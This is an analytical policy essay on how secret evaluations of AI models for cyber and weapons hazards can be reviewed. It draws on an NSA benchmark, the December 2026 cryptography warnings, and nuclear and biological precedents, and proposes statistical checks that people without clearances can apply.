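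The designation also concerns only cyber hazards. In a hazard log, a "not covered" result belongs in the cyber rows and leaves the rows on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons blank. It might be weak evidence about those other hazards, since models that are poor at one difficult technical task are often poor at others. But a model trained mainly on biology could be very bad at hacking and still give dangerous help with a pathogen. Bearman wanted the government to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and a model's ability to speed up AI research.

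Models that a company keeps for its own use are another gap. The government gets 30 days of access before a planned release, so models with no planned release aren't covered. Joe O'Brien, also of the institute, pointed out that companies use their most capable models internally first and sometimes never release them. He wanted NSA to test those models too.

### How much needs to be secret?

The NSA has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. As with DualChem, models could learn the answers to published questions, and questions about unpatched flaws in real software would also help attackers. Hickok, who is otherwise critical of the order, accepts that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

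The case for hiding the threshold as well is weaker. A developer could aim for a score just below a published threshold to avoid early government access, but the system is voluntary, so a reluctant developer can already decline to take part. A general description of the threshold, in the style of OpenAI's definitions, would give attackers little they could use. NSA could also release the number of models it had tested and the number it had found to be covered. With so few leading developers, these totals might identify a particular model, but they would not reveal how anyone attacks a network.

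Hickok, writing for Tech Policy Press, objects mainly to the lack of public accountability. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes some of its criteria and courts can eventually review the records. The comparison is imperfect because the government can keep an unapproved drug off the market, while section 3 gives it no power to stop a model. But the government does help choose which companies get early access to powerful models, and a company it passes over cannot see why.

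She also doubts that foreign governments will trust NSA to certify AI systems for their use. This is a practical problem for American developers as well as a complaint about openness, because foreign customers have to consider that the agency certifying a model's safety also spies on other countries.

The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned about mistakes. NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so if it misjudges how capable attackers already are, it will build that error into the threshold it applies to every model. No outside body with the relevant expertise can notice the error. NNSA's check of Anthropic's nuclear classifier had a similar weakness.

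To remedy this, Mingyan Liu, who wrote the federation's proposal, suggests independent assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These research organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term agreements. The ones Liu names already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not rely on funding from the companies whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

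Carnegie Mellon's evaluation of the cyber signature pilot is some evidence that a second cleared opinion on the NSA benchmark could work. Carnegie Mellon told its sponsor that secret NSA data had added little, and an assessor willing to do that might also report that a threshold is in the wrong place. But the public learned the result of that evaluation from a newspaper, and a second opinion on the benchmark could stay secret too.

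The centres are also more independent of the developers than of the government. The federation counts their existing relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage, and those relationships would save time. But Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint the assessors, and NSA is part of that department, so a centre that embarrassed NSA might worry about its next contract. An assessor without that worry would probably lack the clearances. The proposal would make someone more likely to catch a technical error, but an uncleared reviewer would still have to trust people chosen by the department that runs the test.

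### The cryptography warning of 2 December

In the cryptography case, AI companies found the hazard and took it to the government. Cryptography uses mathematical methods to keep data private and confirm who sent it. On 2 December 2026, NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. After assessing the discoveries with the companies, the agencies concluded that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. They still urged government and industry to upgrade faster, because they expected criminals and foreign adversaries to get similar AI capabilities, according to The Paypers (2026).

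NSA used stronger language in a separate release that day, describing the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, as a "significant threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. NSA also advised them to isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

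Both statements could be true, although they appear to conflict. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argued in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that they answer different questions. Adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit this year still matters for a file that must stay secret for 20 years. The joint statement also rules out only a threat that is "immediate and widespread", so the threat could still be immediate for a few systems, or widespread in five years.

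The agencies did not disclose which cryptography the discoveries affected or what kind of attack they made possible. Without those details, outsiders could not estimate how much computing an attack would take or determine whether it needed a quantum computer. A US official also declined to name the companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, another *Wall Street Journal* report.

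The official told the *Journal* that NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from those in the four papers Anthropic had published on 30 November. NSA's advice supports this. Anthropic's main paper was about the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards, yet NSA left those standards unchanged and told people to move to post-quantum cryptography.

| | Anthropic's papers of 30 November | Discoveries behind the warning of 2 December |
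|---|---|---|
| Who made them | Anthropic, using unreleased Claude models | AI companies that the government has not named |
| What they affect | The mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA | "Some" cryptography in current use |
| Kind of attack | A quantum algorithm that is impractical at real key sizes | Undisclosed |
| Who can examine them | Anyone with the expertise | The companies, the agencies and people they choose to brief |

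### What cryptographers could check

Anthropic's main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The algorithm is asymptotically faster than earlier methods, meaning it overtakes them once the keys are large enough. At the key sizes used in practice, it is far slower than known attacks. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but slightly lowered its long-term confidence in this family of encryption methods.

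The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new outside panel of 21 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions, examined the company's findings and reached a similar conclusion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). By the panel's preliminary estimate, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would not be enough to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The panel expected other researchers to improve the attack and recommended combining methods based on different mathematics.

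Anthropic had shown the findings to several members of the panel before publication, so their review was not fully independent. This matters less than it would for a secret result, because any cryptographer who disagrees with the panel can read the papers and explain why. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published its main claims in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal claims describe the right problem. Nobody can try the attack, because the quantum computers it would need do not exist. For that reason, Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits told the *Wall Street Journal* that findings of this kind are hard to verify.

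Before the papers came out, people had only hints about what they contained. An Anthropic engineer posted a link to the panel's website, and speculation spread that AI had broken the encryption protecting banks and messaging apps. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, posted on the day of publication that he did not think the result affected major cryptocurrencies. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), he later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left such reassurance to "random folks like me". Anyone could check his assessment once the papers were public.

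Outsiders had no papers to consult after the government's warning. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed on something very important but could not yet give all the details, according to Antena 3's *Avertisment global fără precedent de la NSA și giganții Tech*, which relays a CNN report. His post is evidence that someone outside the government and the AI companies took the discoveries seriously. Cryptographers could weigh his reputation, but he had given them no argument to test.

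NSA also told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that it had not approved for government use, including some that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin point out that NSA did not claim anyone had broken or weakened these methods, and that it had approved none of them for these networks anyway. The list therefore doesn't show which methods were weakened. NSA may have been repeating old advice, or it may have hidden one weak method among several sound ones.

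NSA's warning is more believable in one respect because the agency reads foreign communications, so publicly pushing for stronger encryption goes against part of its work. But it had been urging organisations to make this switch for some time, and many were slow to do so. ITPro cites a report that only 27% of companies were on course to have the necessary protections in time. A sceptic could suspect NSA of using a modest discovery to hurry them along. At least eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, publicly supported the switch. This shows that they agree with the advice, which would be sensible even if the discoveries were minor.

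The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) overstates what NSA claimed. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That is a fair account of the public evidence, but it provides limited reassurance because the companies and agencies were withholding the evidence that would settle the question.

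Outsiders who judge AI's abilities in cryptography from published results will tend to underestimate them, because a responsible company publishes harmless results quickly and holds back dangerous ones until people have had time to prepare. In July, Anthropic announced improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The November papers were equally harmless in practice.

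Preparation may take years. A company can often repair an ordinary software flaw with one update, but replacing a cryptographic method means changing every system that uses it. In June Trump gave federal agencies until 2030 and 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. Upgrading also doesn't protect encrypted data that an adversary has already copied. The AI companies have to protect discoveries that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal. Philip Reiner, who heads the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that the companies should secure their models like "national security assets".

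A bank can act on the December warning without knowing what the companies found, because the prospect of quantum computers is already a public reason to upgrade. It has no independent reason to rely on a secret designation of an AI model. If the companies eventually publish their discoveries, cryptographers will also be able to judge whether the agencies were right about the threat. Executive Order 14409, however, does not require NSA to ever release its benchmark, even after the tested models are obsolete.

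## How have other fields reviewed risk assessments that rest on secrets?

US agencies based safety decisions on secret evidence long before anyone tested an AI model for weapons knowledge. The plant that services nuclear weapons needs classified data on how a weapon would behave in an accident. Nuclear power stations have to withstand a hypothetical attack whose details the public can't see. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security ranked biological threats in a report it classified as secret.

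Other people reviewed each of these analyses, with mixed results. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) rewrote its plan for improving safety at the weapons plant after a board with security clearances examined it. A citizens' group won a court ruling that made the nuclear regulator study terrorist attacks, but never saw the details. A scientific committee read the biological report and advised the government not to base decisions on it. The department rejected that advice but adopted some of the committee's other suggestions.

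### Classified answers to a plant's questions

The Pantex Plant in Texas is the main US site for assembling and dismantling nuclear weapons. The contractor that runs it must analyse the hazards of each operation before NNSA will authorise the work. Its engineers know the building, the tools and the procedures, but they depend on the laboratories that designed the weapon to tell them how it would respond if, say, someone dropped it. Much of that information is Restricted Data.

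The Department of Energy's *Hazard Analysis Reports for Nuclear Explosive Operations* (2016) is a public standard for combining the two kinds of knowledge. The current edition is *Hazard Analysis Report for Nuclear Explosive Operations* (2023). Under the 2016 edition, the plant leads the search for accident scenarios, and the laboratories help to define each one. The plant then sends the laboratory a formal request that describes the state of the weapon and the accident, such as a three-foot drop onto a flat steel surface. The laboratory replies with a "weapon response", the probability that the accident would cause a particular harm, ranging from a serious injury to an unintended nuclear detonation.

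The probability of a harm is P(accident) × P(harm | accident). The plant is best placed to estimate P(accident), and the laboratory supplies P(harm | accident). The laboratory keeps the tests and calculations behind its estimate, but it must make them traceable and show them to the government on request. A plant engineer can therefore use the estimate without reading all the work behind it.

NNSA similarly gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators but withheld the classified reasons for them. In weapons work, the standard also covers how the plant uses the information it receives. If the plant is unsure whether an answer fits a scenario, it must ask, and the laboratory must help check that the plant is using the answer properly.

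For the two most violent outcomes, the plant can't go without safety controls just because the accident is unlikely, unless the cause is a natural event such as an earthquake. The laboratory may rule these outcomes out if it puts their probability, given the accident, at one in a billion or less. Nobody can establish so small a probability by testing alone, because 95% confidence would require about three billion trials without a failure. The Department of Energy acknowledges that the laboratories rely heavily on expert judgement.

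Before a laboratory sends its answer, it must have the work reviewed by specialists who took no part in it but know enough to challenge it. The laboratory organises this review itself, so the reviewers may share its assumptions. The laboratories also learn more as the weapons age. When a new finding is solid enough and might mean that an earlier answer is too optimistic, the laboratory must formally notify the plant, which then reconsiders its analysis.

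Safety study groups examine the operation as a whole. NNSA brings together specialists from its own staff, the laboratories and the plant to judge whether the controls would prevent a nuclear accident. A military group reviews complete weapon systems and does its first study before full-scale engineering begins, when designers can still change the weapon quickly and cheaply.

### A watchdog with clearances

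All these reviewers work for NNSA, its contractors or the armed forces. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an outside check. Its staff have clearances, so they can read the hazard analyses. The board publishes unclassified recommendations. It can't order changes, but the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each one.

In February 2019 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board sent the Secretary of Energy a recommendation titled *Uncontrolled Hazard Scenarios and 10 CFR 830 Implementation at the Pantex Plant* (2019). As the title indicates, the board was concerned that some accident scenarios at Pantex lacked adequate controls. The government published the recommendation in March and gave the public a month to comment. Readers could learn that the board saw a problem with the controls without learning how a weapon would respond to any particular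 accident.

The Department of Energy accepted the recommendation but said it matched improvements NNSA had already made. NNSA had described these in its January reply to a draft. It produced a plan in July, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2019) wrote to the secretary in August about its review of that plan. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Tweaking Plan to Implement Safety Board Recommendations for Pantex* (2019) reports that by December a senior NNSA official had told a board meeting that the department had "accepted the need to revise and update" the plan. The Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2019-1, Uncontrolled Hazard Scenarios and 10 CFR 830 Implementation* records that the revision came out in June 2020.

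NNSA's revised *DNFSB 2019-1 Implementation Plan* maintains that the existing controls adequately protected workers and the public, but acknowledges that further actions could reduce the risk. Outsiders can't see the scenarios, so they can't tell how large the correction was, and NNSA might have made some of the improvements anyway. The best evidence that the review had an effect is that NNSA rewrote its plan after the board examined the first version.

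The board has also taken an interest in the laboratories' part of the work. In November 2007 NNSA promised the board a report on how well the laboratories were applying an earlier edition of the standard, and the Department of Energy (2008) sent it in February 2008. The laboratories' work matters because a mistake in a laboratory's answer would pass into the plant's analysis, where the plant's engineers might be unable to spot it.

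### The attack that a power station must withstand

Civilian nuclear power stations are a closer comparison with the misuse of AI than Pantex, whose hazard analyses don't have to cover deliberate unauthorised acts, because the stations' operators must prepare for attackers. Since 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the stations, has required each to have a security plan that can defeat a "design basis threat". This is an imagined attack, described in terms including the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics.

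The commission publishes an outline of the threat but restricts the details. Many of these are Safeguards Information, a legal category for sensitive but unclassified security information. The companies that run the stations receive the details they need, since they have to train guards to meet the threat.

Outsiders can't judge whether the secret number of attackers is right, but they can criticise the principle behind it. In a court challenge to the commission's rule, Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that the threat should not depend on what a private security force can reasonably be expected to defeat. It also objected that the commission had refused to deal with attacks from the air. The court upheld the rule in 2009. The commission's principle is defensible as a division of labour, because the armed forces and police are responsible for attacks too large for a company's guards.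 But it is a poor way to identify hazards, because attackers have no reason to limit themselves to what those guards can defeat.

Public Citizen could make this argument because the commission had published its reasoning, but critics of the secret AI threshold under Executive Order 14409 have no published reasoning to examine.

### Secrecy did not excuse the regulator

In December 2001 the utility PG&E applied to store used nuclear fuel in sealed casks at its Diablo Canyon power station in California. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, and others asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to study what a terrorist attack on the casks would do to the environment. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major decisions and to inform the public that they have done so. The commission refused to include terrorism, and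 the group challenged the refusal in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Thomas, 2006), the court rejected the commission's argument that an attack was too remote and speculative to study. Judge Sidney Thomas, who wrote the opinion, found this argument hard to reconcile with the commission's "top to bottom" review of security after the attacks of September 2001. The commission had also required stations to prepare for attackers for decades.

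The commission then argued that an analysis would be meaningless because nobody could calculate the probability of an attack. Thomas answered that the commission could study likely methods of attack, a site's weak points and possible releases of radioactive material without that number, and already did so in its security work. The group had asked for a study of the range of effects that an attack would be likely to have. The commission was right that the law did not require it to analyse the worst case, but the group had not asked for that.

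The commission's last argument was that sensitive security matters did not belong in a public process. Thomas relied on a 1981 Supreme Court case about a Navy site in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons. He read it to mean that an agency may have to carry out an environmental review even when it can't publish the results. Security concerns could change the procedure, he reasoned, but they did not create "some kind of NEPA waiver", an exemption from the environmental law. He added that the public could still give the commission information, even if the commission could disclose little itself.

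This last point partly answers the sceptic who asks the cleared hushglass team about sand. The team can't tell her anything, but it can check her suggestion in private and add it to the list if it is missing, which may improve the analysis.

Ten years later, in *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit applied the ruling to the redevelopment of a Navy site in San Diego. The Navy had to consider the environmental consequences of a possible terrorist attack, and the court found that it had done so adequately. The rule is not binding nationwide. The commission kept its old position outside the Ninth Circuit, and another appeals court accepted that position in 2009.

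### No right to a closed hearing

After losing in 2006, the commission had its staff study possible attacks on the Diablo Canyon casks, and the staff published a revised assessment in 2007. They had used information from law enforcement and intelligence agencies to select attack scenarios they thought plausible, including the impact of a large aircraft and a ground assault. Even in the most severe scenario, they expected the nearest resident to receive a dose well below 5 rem, the annual limit for US radiation workers. They withheld the specific scenarios and the amount of radioactive material each might release.

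The staff again concluded that the casks would have no significant effect on the environment. The court case had led to an analysis and a dose estimate but had not changed the decision. The analysis could still be useful, since a sound study may confirm that a project is safe. But outsiders could not test the selection of scenarios, on which the dose estimate depended.

Mothers for Peace complained that the assessment did not identify its sources. The commission agreed in part and ordered the staff to list the documents they had used and give the legal ground for withholding each one. It also appointed an official to check that the list was complete. Such a list lets outsiders see that particular documents exist and dispute the reasons for keeping them secret, while revealing little about an attack.

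The group also suspected that the staff had left out a fuel fire that would contaminate a wide area, because the published dose seemed too small for such a fire. The inference was sensible, but the staff might instead have thought the fire implausible, or calculated that it would release less than the group believed. Someone had to look at the secret evidence to find out which explanation was true.

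The group asked for a closed hearing in which its representatives could do that, but the court refused in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Thomas, 2011). The court accepted that the group's lawyer and expert might have the right clearances and that the commission might have procedures for such a hearing. But it found that no law required one, and that the commission could reasonably decide that the risk of disclosure outweighed the benefit, even if a protective order barred participants from repeating what they learned.

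That left the regulator to check its own secret work. Thomas noted that the commissioners had promised to act as a check on their staff. The staff assured the commissioners that they knew about the fire scenarios and that the scenarios did not change the conclusion. The court accepted this assurance as proof that the commission had considered the group's evidence. An outsider can accept the ruling as legally sound without knowing whether the staff were right about the fire.

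### A secret ranking of biological threats

A 2004 presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security to assess biological threats every two years. Its first assessment, in 2006, covered 28 disease agents. Experts estimated the probability of each choice terrorists might make, such as which agent or target to select, and computer models estimated the consequences. The department combined these estimates into a ranking the government could use to decide where to spend money on defence.

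The Department of Homeland Security asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review its method for assessing bioterrorism risk. The council's committee could read the classified report, and the department later declassified parts of it so that the committee could publish its findings. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised "mathematical and statistical mistakes that have corrupted results", needlessly complicated models and a poor treatment of terrorist behaviour. It also recommended that the government not base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it.

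Five of its members explained the main objection in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). The experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices much as they would to an earthquake or a mechanical failure. But terrorists choose a method because they expect it to serve their goals, and can change their plans when they see a new defence. The department had used the probability of each choice as an input to the analysis, and the committee wanted it to be an output.

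Suppose, for example, that an attacker has ten options, of which two would each do 1,000 units of harm and eight would each do 10. If he chooses at random, the expected harm is 208 units (0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 10). Blocking one of the two worst options cuts this to 108, so the defence looks very worthwhile. But an attacker who can tell which options are worst and sees the defence will take the other one and do 1,000 units of harm, the same as he would have done without the defence.

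The committee also thought the models required more detail than scientists had. Parnell and colleagues wrote that the disease-spread models needed figures for which no data existed, giving an illusion of precision. The assessment was hard to use for managing risk, because the people deciding on defences couldn't easily see its assumptions or try out alternatives.

Another criticism was that the department expressed the risk from each agent as a share of the total, so that all the risks added up to 100. An agent with a share of 20 looks equally serious whether the total is ten expected deaths or ten thousand. These shares can help an official divide a fixed budget among diseases, but they are little help in deciding how large the budget should be.

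### The department answers back

The committee's draft went to the Department of Homeland Security in January 2008 to be checked for secrets. The department's staff also disputed its science in *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008). They replied that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already taken terrorists' aims into account. They also argued that the committee's preferred models assumed an attacker knew which option would do the most harm, though even the US government couldn't always predict that.

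This is a fair objection to a model with an all-knowing attacker. The remedy is to model what attackers believe, but the department pointed out that it had even less evidence about their beliefs than about their actions. Fixed probabilities still have a weakness, though, because an estimate made before the government introduces a new defence is a poor guide to what attackers will do afterwards, however well the analyst understood their aims.

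The two sides disagreed about what mathematics the 2006 report contained. The Department of Homeland Security acknowledged one error, in an equation for the number of attacks, but said it had no effect because the results were shares of a total. The department also claimed that the committee had criticised a disease model planned for 2008, and that the 2006 assessment had used that type of model for only six of the 28 agents. The committee's final report still referred to mistakes that had corrupted the results. A reader without a clearance can follow the argument about intelligent attackers, but can't settle these disputes without the classified report and its roughly 1,800 pages of electronic appendices.

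The department observed that the National Academies, the council's parent body, had the committee's work checked by peer reviewers who could not see the classified assessment. The reviewers had only the committee's description of it, so they had no way of noticing if the committee had misread it.

The committee and the department even disagreed about when the committee received the full report. The committee's interim report, published in early 2007, was much more favorable than its final verdict and called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee explained that it had received the department's full report only after publishing the interim one. The National Research Council dates the full report to October 2006, and the department said that it had sent copies that month to the chair and one other member. Both accounts could be true if the copies did not reach the rest of the committee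 in time. The change of verdict still suggests that briefings about a secret analysis may leave a better impression than the analysis itself.

The department said it had already adopted several of the committee's suggestions in its 2008 assessment, which included indirect economic losses and effects on agriculture and the environment. It had also developed a better way of presenting relative risk with help from a committee member. On its website, the Department of Homeland Security (2008) promised to incorporate all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", and posted the committee's report beside its own rebuttal and 287 pages of supporting material. Publishing all this was unusually open, but the department alone would decide which recommendations met those criteria.

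The committee finished its deliberations before the department released the 2008 assessment, so it never reviewed it. Parnell and colleagues knew of the additions for 2008 and wrote that none of them would change the committee's verdict on the method. They urged the department to set up an independent panel of senior technical experts to guide the changes, review the results and report progress to government leaders.

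### What made the reviews effective

| Subject | What was secret | Who reviewed the secret part | What the public received | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons work at Pantex | Weapon designs and responses to accidents | Laboratory peer reviewers, safety study groups and a cleared outside board | The standard, the board's recommendation and NNSA's replies | NNSA revised its plan and agreed to further safety improvements |
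| Fuel storage at Diablo Canyon | Details of attacks and releases | The regulator's own staff and commissioners | The kinds of attack considered, a dose estimate and an index of withheld documents | The regulator carried out a study it had refused to do, but reached the same conclusion |
| Biological threats | The full 2006 assessment | A National Research Council committee | The committee's report and the department's rebuttal | The department extended its next assessment but rejected the main verdict |

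The outside reviewers who could identify specific faults had read the secret work. The safety board questioned particular controls, and the committee examined particular equations. Without that access, Mothers for Peace had to reason backwards from a dose estimate. But access alone was not enough, because the nuclear regulator's staff had all the evidence they needed to study an attack on the casks, and the regulator did not have them study it until a court intervened.

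Reviews also benefited when the reviewers could publish a conclusion without the consent of the agency they were reviewing. Agencies have to remove real secrets from a review, but they can use the same process to remove embarrassing criticism. The Department of Homeland Security checked the committee's draft for secrets while disputing its findings. The committee still published a harsh verdict, which suggests that the department did not use secrecy to suppress it. A safer procedure would assign the security check to officials who had no part in the disputed work.

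Criticism had more effect when someone was responsible for following it up. The energy secretary had to answer the safety board, which then reviewed NNSA's plan and kept writing to the energy department after the revision. The committee on biological threats had finished its work before the next assessment appeared, and by then no one outside the department that produced the assessment was responsible for checking whether it had dealt with the main fault.

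Finally, the public could contribute when agencies separated their methods from their secret data. Statisticians could see that a terrorist is unlike an earthquake without knowing which disease ranked first. Public Citizen didn't need to know the number of attackers to question a limit based on what private guards can defeat. Neither could have found a wrong number in the classified data, so this kind of criticism can supplement a cleared review but not replace it.

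Three American cases can't prove that any of these conditions is necessary. Apart from its procedure, the safety board had the advantage of dealing with one department and fairly few sites. The public record may also understate the effect of the other reviews, because an agency could have corrected a secret figure without telling anyone. Comparing the board with the committee is still informative, because both had access to classified work and the board, which continued its oversight, got a response that was easier to trace.

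### Where AI differs

AI differs from these fields most obviously in speed. More than 15 months passed between the safety board's recommendation on Pantex and NNSA's revised plan. The committee on biological threats took about two years. Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 between April and September 2026. A review that slow would describe a model the developer had already replaced. Descriptions of attackers probably change more slowly than models, so a slow review of them could still be useful.

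New knowledge about a weapon also tends to be about the same weapon as it ages, so a laboratory can correct one answer without changing the rest of the plant's analysis. But a new AI model may gain several abilities at once, and its developer can't assume that last year's answers still apply.

AI hazards also have little or no accident record. Nuclear and biological terrorism are rare too, and the Ninth Circuit was right that an agency can study a danger without knowing its probability. Physicists can calculate how far radioactive material would spread from a damaged cask, even if they can't tell how likely an attack is. With AI, however, the size of the model's contribution is also uncertain. If a chatbot helped a state weapons programme make faster progress, outsiders might never hear of the programme, and even an intelligence agency might struggle to tell what the chatbot had added.

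The developer's legal position may be the hardest difference to overcome. Pantex's contractor is also a private company, but its staff have clearances and it needs NNSA's approval to work on a weapon. A power company needs a licence and receives the details of the attack it must resist. Most employees of an AI developer have no clearance, and the developer usually needs no licence to release a model. The safety board has a legal right to information from the sites it oversees, whereas the main US agreements for testing AI models are voluntary. A cleared reviewer who found a serious omission in a developer's hazard analysis might therefore be unable to explain it to the company or make the company respond.

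## How can people without clearance check the conclusions of an AI hazard analysis?

People without clearances can check whether a conclusion follows from a secret finding, how often the team behind the finding misses hazards, and whether anyone outside that team has read the evidence, but they can't check whether the finding itself is true. Most methods for these checks come from other fields, and there is little public evidence that anyone has applied them to classified tests of AI models.

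### An open argument with a classified annex

A developer can publish the whole argument of its safety case and leave only the secret evidence in a classified annex. In the hushglass example, the developer might argue that its tests covered the steps at which real makers fail, that the model did badly on those steps, and that releasing the model therefore adds little danger. The developer would identify cooling as the difficult step only in the annex. In place of that detail, the public would read the sanitised claim that the tests covered the right steps.

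A reviewer without a clearance can assume that this claim is true and ask whether the conclusion follows. It doesn't, because a model that can't help someone make new panes might still help them repair old ones. She can also assume that the claim is false and ask whether the rest of the argument supports the conclusion. If the developer has good evidence that its safeguards block all questions about hushglass, the conclusion may still hold. If it has none, the case depends on one secret claim, and cleared reviewers should spend their time checking it.

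A reader without clearance still has to trust that the annex supports the public claim. The method fails if the claim is too vague to support anything. For example, "Government experts reviewed the tests" would be true even if the experts had thought the tests useless. The method also fails if the annex goes out of date without anyone outside the agency knowing. The agency would need a duty to warn the developer if it changed its mind about the difficult step, like the duty weapons laboratories have towards the Pantex plant.

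### A log of every redaction

California already requires developers of the largest AI models to explain their redactions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to publish a transparency report with each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

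A more useful log would also identify who made each decision and which conclusion depends on the hidden text. For hushglass it might look like this:

| Hidden text | Reason | Who decided | Conclusion that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paragraphs on test design | Classified | Government agency | The tests covered the difficult steps |
| Forty test questions | Dangerous but unclassified | Developer | The model did badly on those steps |
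| One contractor's name | Trade secret | Developer | None |

With this log, a reader can ignore the contractor, ask an independent expert to review the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and see that only someone with clearance can check the first row.

Readers of the log have to trust that the stated reasons are honest. The California law lets the developer choose what to redact without outside approval. A developer could cite "national security" for a redaction and claim that any further explanation would be dangerous. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It also bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. An employee with a clearance would usually have to report classified details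 to a federal authority, since the state attorney general may not be allowed to read them.

The law has a larger gap for classified evidence, because it applies only to what a developer removes from its own documents. If NSA never explains to a developer why its model is covered, the developer has nothing to redact, and its report will look complete. A good log would therefore also list evidence the developer knows exists but has not seen.

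### A second cleared team

Two teams that list hazards separately can provide some evidence about what both have missed. Suppose an open team lists 40 hazards and a cleared team lists 30. A cleared referee compares the lists and finds 24 hazards on both, so the teams have found 46 different hazards (40 + 30 − 24).

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They tag the fish they catch, put them back, and count how many in a later catch have tags. Here the open team's hazards are the tagged fish. The cleared team found 24 of those 40, or 60%. If it found 60% of all hazards, its 30 entries are 60% of the total, which must be 50:

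*N* ≈ (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

By this estimate, there are four hazards that neither team found. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone makes the total number of hazards uncertain, with a 95% range from the 46 already found to about 55.

The estimate's main assumption is that a hazard on one team's list is no more likely than any other to be on the second team's list. This is rarely true of experts, who read the same textbooks and tend to notice the same things. Shared habits increase the overlap and so make the estimate too low. In the extreme case, if there were ten more hazards that neither team could have imagined, the true total would be 60, but the estimate would still be 50 because all three counts would stay the same. A reviewer should treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

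The method also can't estimate how many hazards only cleared people could find, because it measures the cleared team's success rate against the open team's list, which contains none of them. Suppose the six entries that appear only on the cleared team's list all depend on secrets. The same three counts could fit a total of 46 hazards if the team found every hazard of this kind, or 70 if it found one in five, since there would then be 30 of them.

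Comparing the conclusions of two cleared teams would help, because both teams can find hazards that depend on classified information. The teams should have different sources as well as different offices. Two agencies of one government may have read the same mistaken intelligence report, so a team from an allied country would be a better second team.

Outsiders have to trust that the teams worked separately and that the referee matched the entries sensibly. For example, a referee could reasonably count "helps repair a pane" and "explains why a pane cracked" as one hazard or two. If the referee had matched only 20 entries, the estimate would have been 60 hazards, with ten still missing rather than four.

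### How much a clean report is worth

Sometimes a cleared team releases only the conclusion that it found no serious hazard. A reviewer then needs to know how often the team finds hazards that exist, and can use that rate in Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a hazard remains despite the clean report. The same calculation applies to a model that NSA does not designate as covered.

Suppose *p* and *f* are both 10%. If the team detects 80% of real hazards, the remaining probability is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.81), or about 2.4%. If it detects only 30%, the probability is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.81), or about 8%.

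| Detection rate | Probability of a hazard after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

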